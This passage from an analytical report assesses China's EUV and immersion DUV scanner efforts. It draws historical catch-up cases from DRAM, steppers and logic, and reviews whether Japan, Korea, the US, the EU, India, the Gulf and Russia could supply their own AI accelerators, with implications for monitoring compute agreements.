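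Low-power EUV sources could become useful for metrology well before they are useful for printing chips, because inspecting masks takes much less power than exposing wafers. Discharge-based sources like Zhao's are already used elsewhere to inspect masks and to test how resists behave under EUV light. A Chinese inspection tool could therefore weaken Lasertec's monopoly on patterned-mask inspection with EUV light years before a Chinese scanner weakened ASML's monopoly on EUV scanners.

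### Masks and resist

An EUV mask is a mirror with a patterned absorber on top of its reflective layers. A tiny pit or particle beneath those layers can distort the light, so a manufacturer needs nearly perfect mask blanks, tools to find the defects that remain, and a way to repair them or hide them under the absorber. Reuters did not name a mask supplier for the prototype.

There is at least a promising laboratory result for resist. An abstract posted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* describes a family of tin-based resists that researchers made in batches of hundreds of grams. The best one formed features 20.9 nm wide under EUV light and 9.1 nm wide under an electron beam. The electron-beam lines had an edge roughness of about 2.2 nm, almost a quarter of their width. Researchers can run such EUV tests at a synchrotron, so the result isn't evidence of a working scanner.

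Production needs tonnes of resist that behaves identically from one batch to the next. China hasn't achieved that even for immersion DUV, the previous generation of lithography. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts Chinese suppliers' share of immersion DUV resist at less than 1 percent. A fab with a Chinese scanner might therefore still depend on Japanese chemicals.

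### Domestic immersion DUV scanners

China has made more visible progress with immersion DUV scanners. In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making them and planned to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

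The identification rests on one anonymous source, but public records are consistent with it. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of seven billion yuan (about $1 billion). The company shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography startup linked to the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. The source told Reuters Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known scanner manufacturer.

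Sources disagree about whether customers have received the machines. On 29 July, Reuters reported that deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were expected later in the year. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported the next day that Aishengna had delivered the first five. SMIC had been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce (2026), so some of the disagreement may come from counting test machines as deliveries.

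The new scanners can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure. Nobody has reported using multi-patterning on Aishengna's machine to make 7 nm-class chips. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* predicts that fabs will use the machine mainly for 28 nm chips in cars and home appliances, and reports that it still contains Japanese parts.

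James's headline gives 2038 as the completion date for the first viable domestic scanner capable of 7 nm. Reuters and Korea JoongAng Daily don't mention this date. It could be a forecast of when a Chinese tool will be good enough for commercial 7 nm production. That would be somewhat later than the mid-2030s, which AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses as a starting point for immersion DUV. It could also be a misprint for 2028. Without a stated basis, the date shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

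A successful DUV scanner would demonstrate only some of the technology that EUV needs. Aishengna has to master fast stages, alignment, focus sensors and control software, all of which have close counterparts in an EUV machine. It doesn't have to make tin plasma, multilayer mirrors or reflective masks, or run its stages in a vacuum. Reliable production at SMIC would be encouraging evidence about the Shenzhen project's stages, alignment, sensors and software, which outsiders know least about, but it would provide little evidence about the optics.

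DUV scanners could also help the EUV effort by giving Chinese toolmakers customers. Ahn told Korea JoongAng Daily that ASML's real strength is its close work with suppliers and leading chipmakers, whose feedback improves each generation. SMIC and CXMT can now give Aishengna that feedback. A few machines on test don't guarantee success, though. JP Morgan analysts quoted by Reuters said success depends on yield, alignment, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

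Twenty-five machines by the end of 2027 would be few beside the roughly 1,400 ASML DUV systems that Korea JoongAng Daily counts in China, but they could still matter for chip accounting. Suppose each processed 100 wafers an hour, about a third of Nikon's rate, for 70 percent of the time, and a 7 nm-class wafer needed 40 immersion exposures. Together they could handle

25 × 100 × 0.7 × 730 hours ÷ 40 ≈ 32,000 wafers a month

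That is more than Nikkei's estimate of all the advanced wafers China was making in February 2026. The figure assumes that the machines align well enough for 7 nm, which nobody has shown, and that fabs use them for nothing else. None of the machines would appear in ASML's or Nikon's sales records, so a scanner register would also need Aishengna's.

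## Historical cases: how long catching up has taken

Earlier attempts to catch up in chipmaking offer a way to estimate how many more years of work the Shenzhen EUV prototype needs, which can't be determined from press reports. These attempts serve as a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. The estimate depends on which start and end points are used, so the table measures every case from when a state or company committed itself to a programme to when it reached volume production within one technology generation of the leader.

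| Programme | Start | Outcome | Years | Access to foreign technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, DRAM | 1976 | Reached about 1980 | 4 | Open |
| Samsung, DRAM | 1983 | Reached 1989 | 6 | Open; imported nearly all its equipment |
| Nikon, steppers | 1976 | Reached by 1983 | 7 | Open |
| GlobalFoundries, logic | 2009 | Reached 2016, gave up 2018 | 7 | Open; licensed Samsung's process |
| ASML, DUV scanners | 1984 | Reached about 1995 | 11 | Open; bought German lenses |
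| TSMC, logic | 1987 | Reached about 1999 | 12 | Open; Philips supplied the first process |
| Canon, EUV | 1998 | Gave up by 2009 | – | No licence to key US research |
| Nikon, EUV | 1998 | Gave up in 2011 | – | No licence to key US research |
| East Germany, chips | 1977 | Not reached by 1990 | – | Embargo, with smuggling |
| Soviet Union, chips | 1962 | Not reached by 1991 | – | Embargo, with smuggling |
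| SMIC, logic | 2000 | More than one generation behind in 2026 | – | Restricted, more tightly since 2020 |
| Shanghai Micro Electronics, scanners | 2002 | More than one generation behind in 2026 | – | Restricted in recent years |

The end dates for ASML and TSMC are approximate because both closed the gap gradually. The table leaves out ASML's EUV programme because ASML had no leader to catch up with in EUV, but the programme is the best guide to how long an EUV scanner takes to develop.

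### How the successful followers did it

For years, Japanese companies kept falling behind in memory chips just as they were about to catch up with American ones. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, describes how American companies moved to the 4-kilobit DRAM just as Japanese companies were closing in on the 1-kilobit chip, and to the 16-kilobit chip once Japanese companies had nearly mastered the 4-kilobit one. In 1976 the Japanese government and the main computer companies began the VLSI Project, a four-year research programme to which the government contributed $300 million, according to CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*. The companies began working on two generations at once, and by 1979 Japan had a 64-kilobit chip at almost the same time as the United States.

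Japanese companies also put more effort into manufacturing than into design. When Hewlett-Packard compared 16-kilobit chips in 1980, those from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one. Researchers still disagree about how much the VLSI Project contributed. Only 15 to 20 percent of its budget went to joint laboratories. Japanese chipmakers were also already investing 17.8 percent of their sales between 1973 and 1978, while American chipmakers invested 12 percent.

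The project also gave Nikon its start in steppers, the machines that print a wafer one small field at a time. In SEMI's *Oral History Interview Shoichiro Yoshida*, the former Nikon executive recalls that the consortium ordered the company's first stepper and that NEC and Toshiba were early commercial customers. Nikon delivered that first machine in 1978, the year the American company GCA announced its own. *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*, by Chuma and Aoshima, puts GCA's share of the stepper market at about 90 percent in 1980, but Nikon led the Japanese market by 1983. Nikon had relevant experience before it built steppers, having supplied projection lenses for mask-making equipment since the 1960s, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

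Samsung started further behind. In the early 1980s a Korean government research institute argued in a confidential report that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million and a large home market, neither of which Korea had. Samsung went ahead anyway, and its first DRAM, a 64-kilobit chip developed in 1983, cut the gap to the leaders from ten years to four, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. By 1989 Samsung had caught up with its Japanese rivals on 4-megabit chips, and in 1991 it became the first company to mass-produce 16-megabit chips.

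Foreign equipment made this possible. Shin reports that Korea imported 97 percent of its chipmaking equipment in 1989. Samsung moved early to 8-inch wafers during a recession, when toolmakers were offering discounts, so it paid 1.2 times as much as for a 6-inch line and got 1.8 times the output. SMIC can't make an equivalent move today because it can't buy the tool that would help it most, an EUV scanner. Samsung was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan set a floor under DRAM prices, which helped new entrants recover their investment.

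ASML had less than 10 percent of the lithography market in 1990 and became the largest supplier in 2002. It bought its lenses from Zeiss, its stages from Philips and its lasers mainly from the American company Cymer, while Nikon and Canon made their own lenses and stages. Industry experts told Chuma and Aoshima that the Japanese lenses were better until the mid-1990s, when the difference virtually disappeared. Chuma and Aoshima don't think outsourcing explains ASML's success, but they conclude that keeping research inside one company became a serious handicap as lithography came to depend more on science. China's scanner programme has to develop most of the supply chain at home, so it may face a similar handicap on a larger scale.

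TSMC took 12 years to come close to the leaders and about 31 to pass Intel, which it did in 2018 with its 7 nm process. It got its original process technology from Philips and could buy any machine on the market throughout that period.

### Programmes that fell short

Nikon and Canon were the world's two leading lithography companies when Japan's EUV programme began in 1998, yet both failed at EUV. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, points to the US government's refusal to let EUV LLC, the Intel-led consortium that paid for the EUV research in US national laboratories, license the results to Japanese toolmakers. ASML joined the consortium in 1999. Japan nevertheless had an early prototype by 2002, and Nikon reported in 2007 that it would ship two EUV machines to customers. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon followed in 2011 as costs rose.

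Nikon was held back both by denied access and by having backed a rival technology, which used electrons instead of light, until 2005. Costs were also so high that even ASML, which succeeded, ran short of money in 2012 and raised $6 billion in commitments from Intel, Samsung and TSMC in return for shares. Nikon's experience shows that a prototype doesn't always lead to production.

GlobalFoundries failed to keep up even though it could buy from any foreign supplier. AMD created the company in 2009 by spinning off its factories. In 2016 GlobalFoundries was making 14 nm chips with a process licensed from Samsung, which put it close enough to the frontier to meet the rule. Two years later it abandoned its 7 nm process because it couldn't justify the cost. A subsidised producer might have continued, but only if customers or a government were willing to pay for each new generation.

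East Germany came closest to what people fear or hope China will do. According to Jungle World, the Politburo decided in February 1986 to develop a one-megabit memory chip, and engineers had working samples in under three years, partly with equipment they developed themselves. DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip* dates the presentation of the chip to Erich Honecker, the East German leader, to 12 September 1988. Toshiba had by then been mass-producing such chips for two years, and each East German chip would have cost 100 times as much. If success meant only producing a working sample, this would be one of the fastest successes among the historical cases.

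The gap between East German and Western chip costs had been growing with each generation. A 64-kilobit chip cost East Germany 40 marks, about nine times the Western price, and a 256-kilobit chip cost 534 marks, roughly 90 times the Western price. The review essay *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR* describes the industry's most admirable achievements as copying, espionage and smuggling. Despite massive investment, the industry remained seven or eight years behind the United States. The Soviet Union, which had built a chip research city at Zelenograd near Moscow in the 1960s and also copied American designs, never caught up either.

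East Germany's relevance to China depends on why it failed. Many historians blame central planning, which discouraged risk and wasted resources. China's chip companies compete for customers and profits, so if that explanation is right, the East German case is weak evidence about them. Olaf Klenke, one of the historians in the review, argues instead that the Soviet bloc fell behind because it was cut off from an increasingly international division of labour. His explanation applies more directly to a country building its own scanners, although China still trades with most of the world, while East Germany could sell little outside its own bloc.

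China's SMIC began in 2000 and can make 7 nm-class chips, while TSMC has moved on through 5 and 3 nm to 2 nm. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* cautions against claims, based on taking chips apart, that SMIC is only three years behind. Taking a chip apart doesn't reveal how many others the fab had to discard. The gap is about five years by date of production, since TSMC reached volume at 7 nm in 2018 and SMIC's version appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023.

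In lithography the delay is about 20 years. ASML introduced its first immersion machine for volume production in 2006. Shanghai Micro Electronics, founded in 2002, had not brought one into volume production by 2026. That year Aishengna, which reportedly took over some of Shanghai Micro's engineers, began building immersion scanners.

### Testing the reference class

The six programmes that met the rule took a median of seven years. That number is too optimistic for China, partly because it leaves out the other six, which gave up, collapsed or are still trying. The median for all twelve is more than 12 years. Even this list probably has too few failures, since people write more about Samsung than about Wuhan Hongxin, a Chinese foundry project that collapsed around 2020 without making a chip. Shin acknowledges the same bias in the theory he starts from, which an economic historian derived from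 countries that caught up.

The start dates are biased too. Japan's government had been funding computer and chip projects since 1962, and Samsung entered the chip business in 1974. The VLSI Project and Samsung's 1983 decision look like the points when Japan and Samsung committed because those attempts worked. With the earlier dates, Japan took 18 years and Samsung 15, and the median for the six successes rises from 7 years to 11.5.

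Catching up may also have become harder. The lead in memory passed from the United States to Japan and then to Korea, but Shin found that it did not change hands again in the two decades after Samsung took it. Samsung had learned from its own rise and invested in new wafer sizes before its rivals did. From 1993 to 2000, it spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM each year as the average of its four main Japanese competitors.

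The biggest difference between China and the six successful followers is that all six could buy the same tools as the leaders. The table has only four completed programmes that were denied important technology (Canon, Nikon, East Germany and the Soviet Union). They lasted between 11 and 29 years and none succeeded, so those cases alone give no typical time to success.

Four failures don't prove that success is impossible. If every such programme had an even chance, all four would fail one time in 16. The four also form two related pairs, and if each pair counts as a single case, the odds of seeing only failures rise to one in four. The four also faced different restrictions. Nikon and Canon lacked a licence but could buy parts almost anywhere, while East Germany had to smuggle machines. China is somewhere in between, with a large stock of DUV scanners and no legal way to buy EUV.

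No country has a complete national chip supply chain, according to *Silicon Triangle* (Diamond, Ellis and Schell, 2023). Even ASML reportedly makes only 15 percent of an EUV machine itself and relies on about 5,000 suppliers. If independence means having a complete national supply chain, past successes at catching up can't show how long it should take China.

Some evidence suggests that China could catch up faster. A follower knows that the design works and can hire people who have already built it. In 2001 a senior Samsung engineer moved to the struggling Korean company Hynix, now SK Hynix, and introduced Samsung's production methods. Shin considers this crucial to Hynix's recovery a few years later. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen could be similarly valuable. China also has far more money and a far larger home market than East Germany had.

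Countries under embargo have also succeeded in other fields. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and spacecraft while it was falling behind in chips. But a chip programme has to make millions of nearly identical parts, whereas a nuclear programme can succeed with a few devices at almost any price.

### What ASML's EUV programme implies for China

According to *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), ASML's own history, the company started its EUV programme in 1997 and in 2001 assigned a small team to build a prototype. By this account, the team succeeded in 2006, when ASML shipped machines to research centres in Belgium and New York. Reuters dates the first working prototype to 2001. Using the 2006 date shortens the interval from prototype to volume production from 18 years to 13.

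| ASML milestone | Year | Years until the first commercial products (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype scanners shipped | 2006 | 13 |
| First full-field test chips | 2008 | 11 |
| Pre-production machine shipped | 2010 | 9 |
| Production machine shipped | 2013 | 6 |

The Shenzhen prototype was completed in early 2025, so adding 13 years gives 2038. Even that date assumes it was as advanced as ASML's prototypes, which were complete scanners, while the Shenzhen machine has reportedly produced light but no chips.

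The Chinese government's target of 2028 is for working chips, so the fairer comparison is with ASML's first test chips, which came two years after its prototypes shipped. Three years is a reasonable target if the Shenzhen machine can already print patterns. If China made its first working chips in 2028 and then took as long as ASML did to reach volume production, another 11 years, it would get there in 2039, or in 2041 if the first chips came in 2030, the date project insiders give.

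ASML's delays came mainly from the light source. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* reports that Cymer had an unstable 30-watt source in 2007 and that the first demonstration of a route to 250 watts came in 2014. The first prototypes processed about one wafer every 20 hours. By early 2014 ASML had reached nine wafers an hour, still less than a tenth of what its customers wanted.

Official long-term targets were a poor guide to these delays. When EUV LLC formed in 1997, it aimed to have a machine ready for fabs in 2004, but customers didn't sell products made with EUV until 2019. Short-term targets were more accurate. Around 2008, *Extreme UltraViolet Lithography*, by Benschop, Banine and colleagues, expected ASML to ship pre-production machines in 2009, and the first shipped in 2010. By analogy, a Chinese announcement that a machine will ship next year would deserve more trust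 than a target date for mass production.

Some new lithography machines have reached production much faster. ASML went from its first immersion scanner in 2003 to one for volume production in just three years. But immersion mainly added water to a scanner that already worked, whereas EUV required changes to almost every part of the machine. China would have to match ASML's three-year immersion schedule to mass-produce chips with EUV by 2028.

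An estimate shorter than 13 years needs a reason why China could skip some of the work ASML did after 2006. Knowing that EUV works lets a follower skip the search for a successor to DUV, but the industry did most of that search before 2006. In 1997 an American industry group ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors, and researchers had considered wavelengths from 4 to 40 nm. Experienced engineers save more time, because they remember which source designs failed and how to keep tin off the mirrors. Chipmakers can also start with published knowledge of masks and resists, which ASML's first customers had to develop alongside the machine.

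The best reason to expect a shorter interval is that China could accept a slower machine. ASML had to make EUV cheaper than multi-patterning for companies with a choice. Suppose that China settled for nine wafers an hour, a rate ASML reached eight years after its first prototypes shipped. With the machine running 70 percent of the time and ten EUV layers on each chip, one scanner could process

9 × 0.70 × 730 hours ÷ 10 ≈ 460 wafers a month

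About 44 such machines would be enough for 20,000 wafers a month. Adding eight years to 2025 gives 2033, five years earlier than the date the full interval gives. But China would then need 44 sets of mirrors, and making them could take up the time it saved on the light source.

### A moving frontier and a fixed level

All these cases measure followers against a leader that keeps improving. Customers began using EUV in volume in 2019, and ASML shipped its first High-NA machine to Intel in December 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A Chinese scanner equal to ASML's 2019 model might therefore arrive two generations late. How long it takes to catch a moving leader depends on the difference between the two speeds:

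years to catch up = gap in generations ÷ (follower's generations per year − leader's generations per year)

Samsung's rise in DRAM fits the formula well. In 1983 it was about four years behind the leaders, or 1.3 generations if a DRAM generation took three years. It then advanced four generations in seven years, from 64-kilobit chips in 1984 to 16-megabit chips in 1991. That is 0.57 generations a year, compared with the leaders' 0.33. At those rates, the formula gives a catch-up time of 5.6 years, or around the end of 1989, which is about when Samsung drew level.

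The same formula gives long catch-up times for a follower that is only slightly faster than the leader. Suppose the follower is three generations behind and needs to come within one, and that it takes two years per generation while the leader takes 2.5. Gaining two generations on the leader would take 2 ÷ (0.5 − 0.4), or 20 years. The same follower would need four years to reach a fixed level two generations above its current one. SMIC isn't currently gaining, judging by the small increase in density that Epoch AI expects from its next process.

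For AI chips, China has already reached one useful fixed level. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading training chip in 2020, on a 7 nm process, and SMIC now makes accelerators on a somewhat denser one. Chips like these can still do a lot of training. Suppose that a state had 100,000 Ascend 950s, each peaking at half a petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic (half its rated speed in FP8), and used 30 percent of that peak for 90 days:

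100,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is nearly six times the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outside researchers estimate it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The 30 percent may be too high, given DeepSeek's trouble training on Ascend chips, but even 10 percent would be enough to train two such models in three months.

The right measure depends on what an agreement limits. If it aims to keep one country's computing capacity from overtaking another's, the moving frontier is the right comparison, and China's disadvantage could last for decades. If it bans training runs above a fixed number of operations, a state with enough old chips can break it. Better training methods would also let the same chips produce more capable models over time. Inspectors enforcing a fixed limit would therefore need to count Chinese accelerators now, well before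 China has an EUV scanner.

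## National programmes: whether states beyond China could supply their own AI chips

To supply its own accelerators, a state needs companies on its territory that design accelerators, make leading-edge logic (5 nm or below), make HBM, package the logic with the HBM, and build the lithography tools that the fabs use. The table applies these five requirements to plants that already produce something, not to plans. "Yes" means commercial production at or near the frontier. "Partly" means the work is small in scale, less advanced, foreign-owned or still at the pilot stage.

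| State | Accelerator design | Leading-edge logic | HBM | Advanced packaging | Lithography tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | DUV only |
| South Korea | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Light sources only |
| European Union | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| India | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Russia | Partly | No | No | No | 350 nm only |
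| Gulf states | No | No | No | No | No |

No state passes all five parts. The United States, South Korea and the European Union would pass together, which is roughly how the supply chain works now. Taiwan leads in logic and packaging but buys its scanners from ASML.

### Japan

Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with state backing, is trying to bring Japan back to leading-edge logic with a 2 nm fab in Chitose, Hokkaido. It has had a lot of foreign help. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) reports that IBM supplied the process, that more than 150 Rapidus engineers went to Albany, New York, to learn it, and that ASML delivered the fab's first EUV scanner in December 2024. By July 2025 Rapidus had made transistors that behaved as expected.

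Rapidus has found whole circuits harder to make. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company missed its milestone for working SRAM and had trouble with contamination in its cleanroom. SRAM is the fast memory on a processor die, and chipmakers use it to test a new process because it packs many identical transistors tightly together. A one-megabit block with six transistors per bit has about 6.3 million transistors, so for 90 percent of such blocks to work without repairs, no more than about one transistor in 60 million can fail.

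In December 2026 Rapidus delayed production of some of its chips. CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* reports that some will still enter production in the year ending March 2028, and the rest the following year or later. The company says customers now want more demanding specifications. ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), citing Nikkei, identifies the delayed products as high-performance AI chips, which were likely to bring the largest orders. Rapidus's first output will therefore add little to Japan's supply of accelerators.

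The fab could matter a great deal later. Rapidus plans to start at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year. At 30 usable dies per wafer, 25,000 wafers a month would give

25,000 × 12 × 30 = 9 million dies a year

or enough for 4.5 million accelerators with two dies each, before packaging losses. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in 2026 is 5.9 million. But the 30 dies are an assumption, since Rapidus hasn't published a yield, and with eight HBM stacks each, that many accelerators would need 36 million stacks.

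Rapidus, Japan's state-backed chipmaker, is constrained less by money than by a lack of customers. Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026) puts planned state support at more than ¥3 trillion (about $19 billion) by the end of fiscal 2027. Private investment is smaller, with 32 companies contributing ¥167.6 billion to the funding round announced in February (Rapidus, 2026). Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that stable 2 nm production will cost about ¥5 trillion. In July, Tom's Hardware reported that more than 60 companies were in talks with Rapidus but none had signed a volume order.

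For the other parts of the test, Japan relies partly on pilot lines and foreign companies. Rapidus has been equipping a packaging pilot line in a Seiko Epson plant since April 2025, according to Design & Reuse. TechPowerUp reports that Japan offered the American company Micron up to ¥192 billion for a memory plant and another ¥25 billion for HBM production there. TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips at its second fab in Kumamoto from around 2028, so Japan could get leading-edge logic from TSMC before AI chips from Rapidus.

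Japan is most independent in older lithography. Nikon makes immersion DUV scanners, and other Japanese companies supply lasers, photoresist, and coating and etching tools. If Japan lost access to ASML, it could in principle make 7 nm-class chips with multi-patterning, as SMIC does, but using domestic scanners. It would still have to develop that process. Rapidus's 2 nm plan, however, depends entirely on EUV. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, producing 25,000 wafers a month would take about five of ASML's current EUV scanners, so inspectors could use ASML's delivery records to detect such an expansion early.

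Rapidus might also be unusually easy to monitor. The Japanese government is its largest shareholder, holds a veto over major decisions, and owns the buildings and equipment through a state agency. If Japan joined an agreement, it could open the fab to inspectors without persuading a private owner.

### South Korea and the United States

South Korea already makes leading-edge logic and most of the world's HBM, and Samsung can package the two together. The country's accelerator designers are much smaller than Nvidia. Rebellions has its chips made by Samsung, while FuriosaAI has used TSMC. Samsung's weakness is yield. In November 2025 TrendForce relayed reports that about 55 to 60 percent of Samsung's 2 nm chips worked, and that the company had postponed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029 to focus on raising that share. In April 2025 the South Korean government raised its support package for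 the industry to 33 trillion won, about $23 billion.

Of the major producers, Korea most clearly depends on ASML. It has the engineers, memory and fabs, but its companies couldn't expand frontier production without new scanners.

The United States has the best accelerator designers and, in Intel, a domestic manufacturer of leading-edge logic. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and in August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. TSMC's Arizona fabs add capacity, but TSMC is a Taiwanese company and controls the manufacturing process.

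Memory and packaging are further behind. Micron has made its HBM mainly in Asia. SK Hynix planned to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2028, and the packaging company Amkor planned to begin production in Arizona the same year. If these projects stay on schedule, most of the work of making an accelerator could be done in the United States by the end of the decade, but the fabs would still use Dutch scanners with German mirrors. The Netherlands also depends on the United States, because ASML builds its EUV light sources in San Diego.

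### The European Union, India and the Gulf

The European Union has the rarest capability, EUV lithography, but does little of the other work needed to make AI chips. Intel makes chips with EUV in Ireland, but the EU has no HBM manufacturer or large CoWoS-style packaging industry. Its accelerator companies, such as Axelera AI in the Netherlands, mostly design chips for running models rather than training them.

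The EU's 2023 Chips Act aimed to mobilise €43 billion and raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors projected a share of 11.7 percent. Intel cancelled its planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, that year. The TSMC-led fab in Dresden is planned to begin production in 2027, but it is designed to make 12 to 28 nm chips, mainly for cars and industry, so it would not add to Europe's supply of leading-edge accelerators.

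India is starting with older nodes. Its 2021 semiconductor programme had a budget of 760 billion rupees, about $10 billion. The largest project is a fab in Dholera, Gujarat, which Tata is building with Taiwan's PSMC. The plan the government approved in 2024 was to make 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and above, with the first chips by the end of 2026. India also has many chip designers, most of whom work for foreign companies. Micron chose Gujarat for a plant that assembles and tests ordinary memory. These projects could give India a chip industry within a few years, but not one that makes accelerators.

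The Gulf states have bought computing capacity instead. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala owns most of GlobalFoundries, but this hasn't given the Gulf manufacturing capability, because the company's fabs are in other countries and it gave up on 7 nm chips in 2018. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that TSMC and Samsung had discussed building fabs in the United Arab Emirates. Such a fab would rely on imported machines and probably on foreign engineers.

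### Russia's own lithography

Russia is the exception to the dependence on ASML. Sanctions have cut it off from the company's machines and it is trying to build its own, but it is very far behind.

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre, near Moscow, developed a 350 nm lithography machine with the Belarusian company Planar. CNews' *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа* (2026) reports that the first production unit was due to reach a customer in December 2026, at a base price of 392 million roubles. The machine can process 43 wafers an hour, each 200 mm in diameter. The customer, Mapper, which began as a subsidiary of a Dutch lithography company, makes tiny sensors rather than processors and can handle only 5,000 wafers a year.

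The centre's next machine is for 130 nm. Russia's industry minister told reporters in September that its development was moving confidently towards completion, according to RIA Novosti's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026). Two months later, *Создателя российского литографа на 130 нм оштрафовали на 139 млн рублей* (2026) reported that his ministry was demanding 139 million roubles from the centre for late delivery of a stage due in March. The centre blamed EU sanctions for making it harder to work with foreign suppliers, which means that Russia's alternative to ASML's machines still uses foreign parts.

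The centre expects to begin regular deliveries in 2027. In *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, Shilov (2026) considers volume production unlikely before 2029 and puts the machine 25 years behind modern equipment. The whole contract is worth 5.55 billion roubles, or about $70 million at 80 roubles to the dollar. That is roughly a quarter of the price of one ASML EUV scanner.

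Chips of this generation can't compete in AI. Intel's 130 nm processors of the early 2000s had about half a million transistors per square millimetre, while SMIC's best process fits 113 million. At that older density, a chip with as many transistors as the two dies in an Ascend 950 would cover about 1,800 square centimetres, which is more than the area of two and a half 300 mm wafers.

Russia's longer-term plan is more unusual. The Institute for Physics of Microstructures in Nizhny Novgorod wants to use light of 11.2 nm instead of the 13.5 nm that ASML uses. It would make the light with xenon, which leaves no tin on the mirrors, and reflect it with layers of ruthenium and beryllium. Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* gives three stages:

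| Years | Chip generation | Mirrors in the objective | Alignment error | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 40 nm | 2 | 10 nm | More than 5 |
| 2029–2032 | 28 nm, possibly 14 nm | 4 | 5 nm | More than 50 |
| 2033–2036 | Below 10 nm | 6 | 2 nm | More than 100 |

The argument for the design is reasonable. By the Rayleigh criterion, the shorter wavelength would lower the smallest printable half-pitch from about 10 nm to 8.5 nm at the same numerical aperture. Nikolai Chkhalo, who leads the work, defends the choice of wavelength in *New concept for the development of high-performance X-ray lithography*. He also told Tom's Hardware that ASML's machines are so complex because the largest factories need very high productivity, and that nobody in Russia needs this.

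But Tom's Hardware's *Russia plans EUV chipmaking tools that it says will be cheaper* points out that the unusual 11.2 nm wavelength is incompatible with existing EUV infrastructure, so Russia couldn't buy or copy other countries' parts and would need its own lithography ecosystem, including mirrors and resists. The first machine would also expose an area of at most 3 by 3 mm per exposure. One Ascend 950 die covers about 400 square millimetres, so the machine would have to join at least 45 exposures without visible seams for every layer.

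Russia's target dates are also hard to trust. An earlier plan called for a 7 nm-capable tool by 2028, but the new roadmap puts anything below 10 nm in 2033 at the earliest. Soha's *Nga vừa gia nhập Top quốc gia làm chủ*, citing the Russian news agency TASS, gives official targets of 28 nm in 2027 and 14 nm in 2030, but the institute's roadmap doesn't reach 28 nm until at least 2029. If Russia obtains advanced accelerators in the next decade, it will almost certainly import them.

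### Lithography without ASML

Three companies outside China and Russia have proposed technologies that could weaken ASML's position. Only one has delivered a complete machine.

Canon's nanoimprint machine presses a patterned mask into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the mask off. Because it doesn't project an image, its resolution depends on the mask rather than on a wavelength. Canon announced the machine in October 2023, saying it could print lines 14 nm wide, fine enough for the 5 nm node. In September 2024 it shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium.

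That delivery shows that the machine exists, but not that a fab can make processors with it at an acceptable yield. The mask touches every wafer, so a trapped particle can damage the pattern and then the mask. Suppose each imprinted layer added 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre. Ten such layers would add one, and for a die of 4 cm² they would multiply the yield by

exp(−4 × 1) ≈ 0.018

which leaves fewer than 2 percent of the dies that would otherwise have worked. Memory tolerates defects better because it has spare rows and columns, and the flash-memory maker Kioxia has worked with Canon on the technique for years. A Chinese or Russian fab couldn't count on buying the machine either, since Japan controls exports of advanced chipmaking equipment.

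xLight, an American start-up, wants to replace only ASML's light source. It plans to use a free-electron laser, in which an accelerator sends electrons through a row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons wiggle and emit light with a wavelength of

λ = λᵤ ÷ (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

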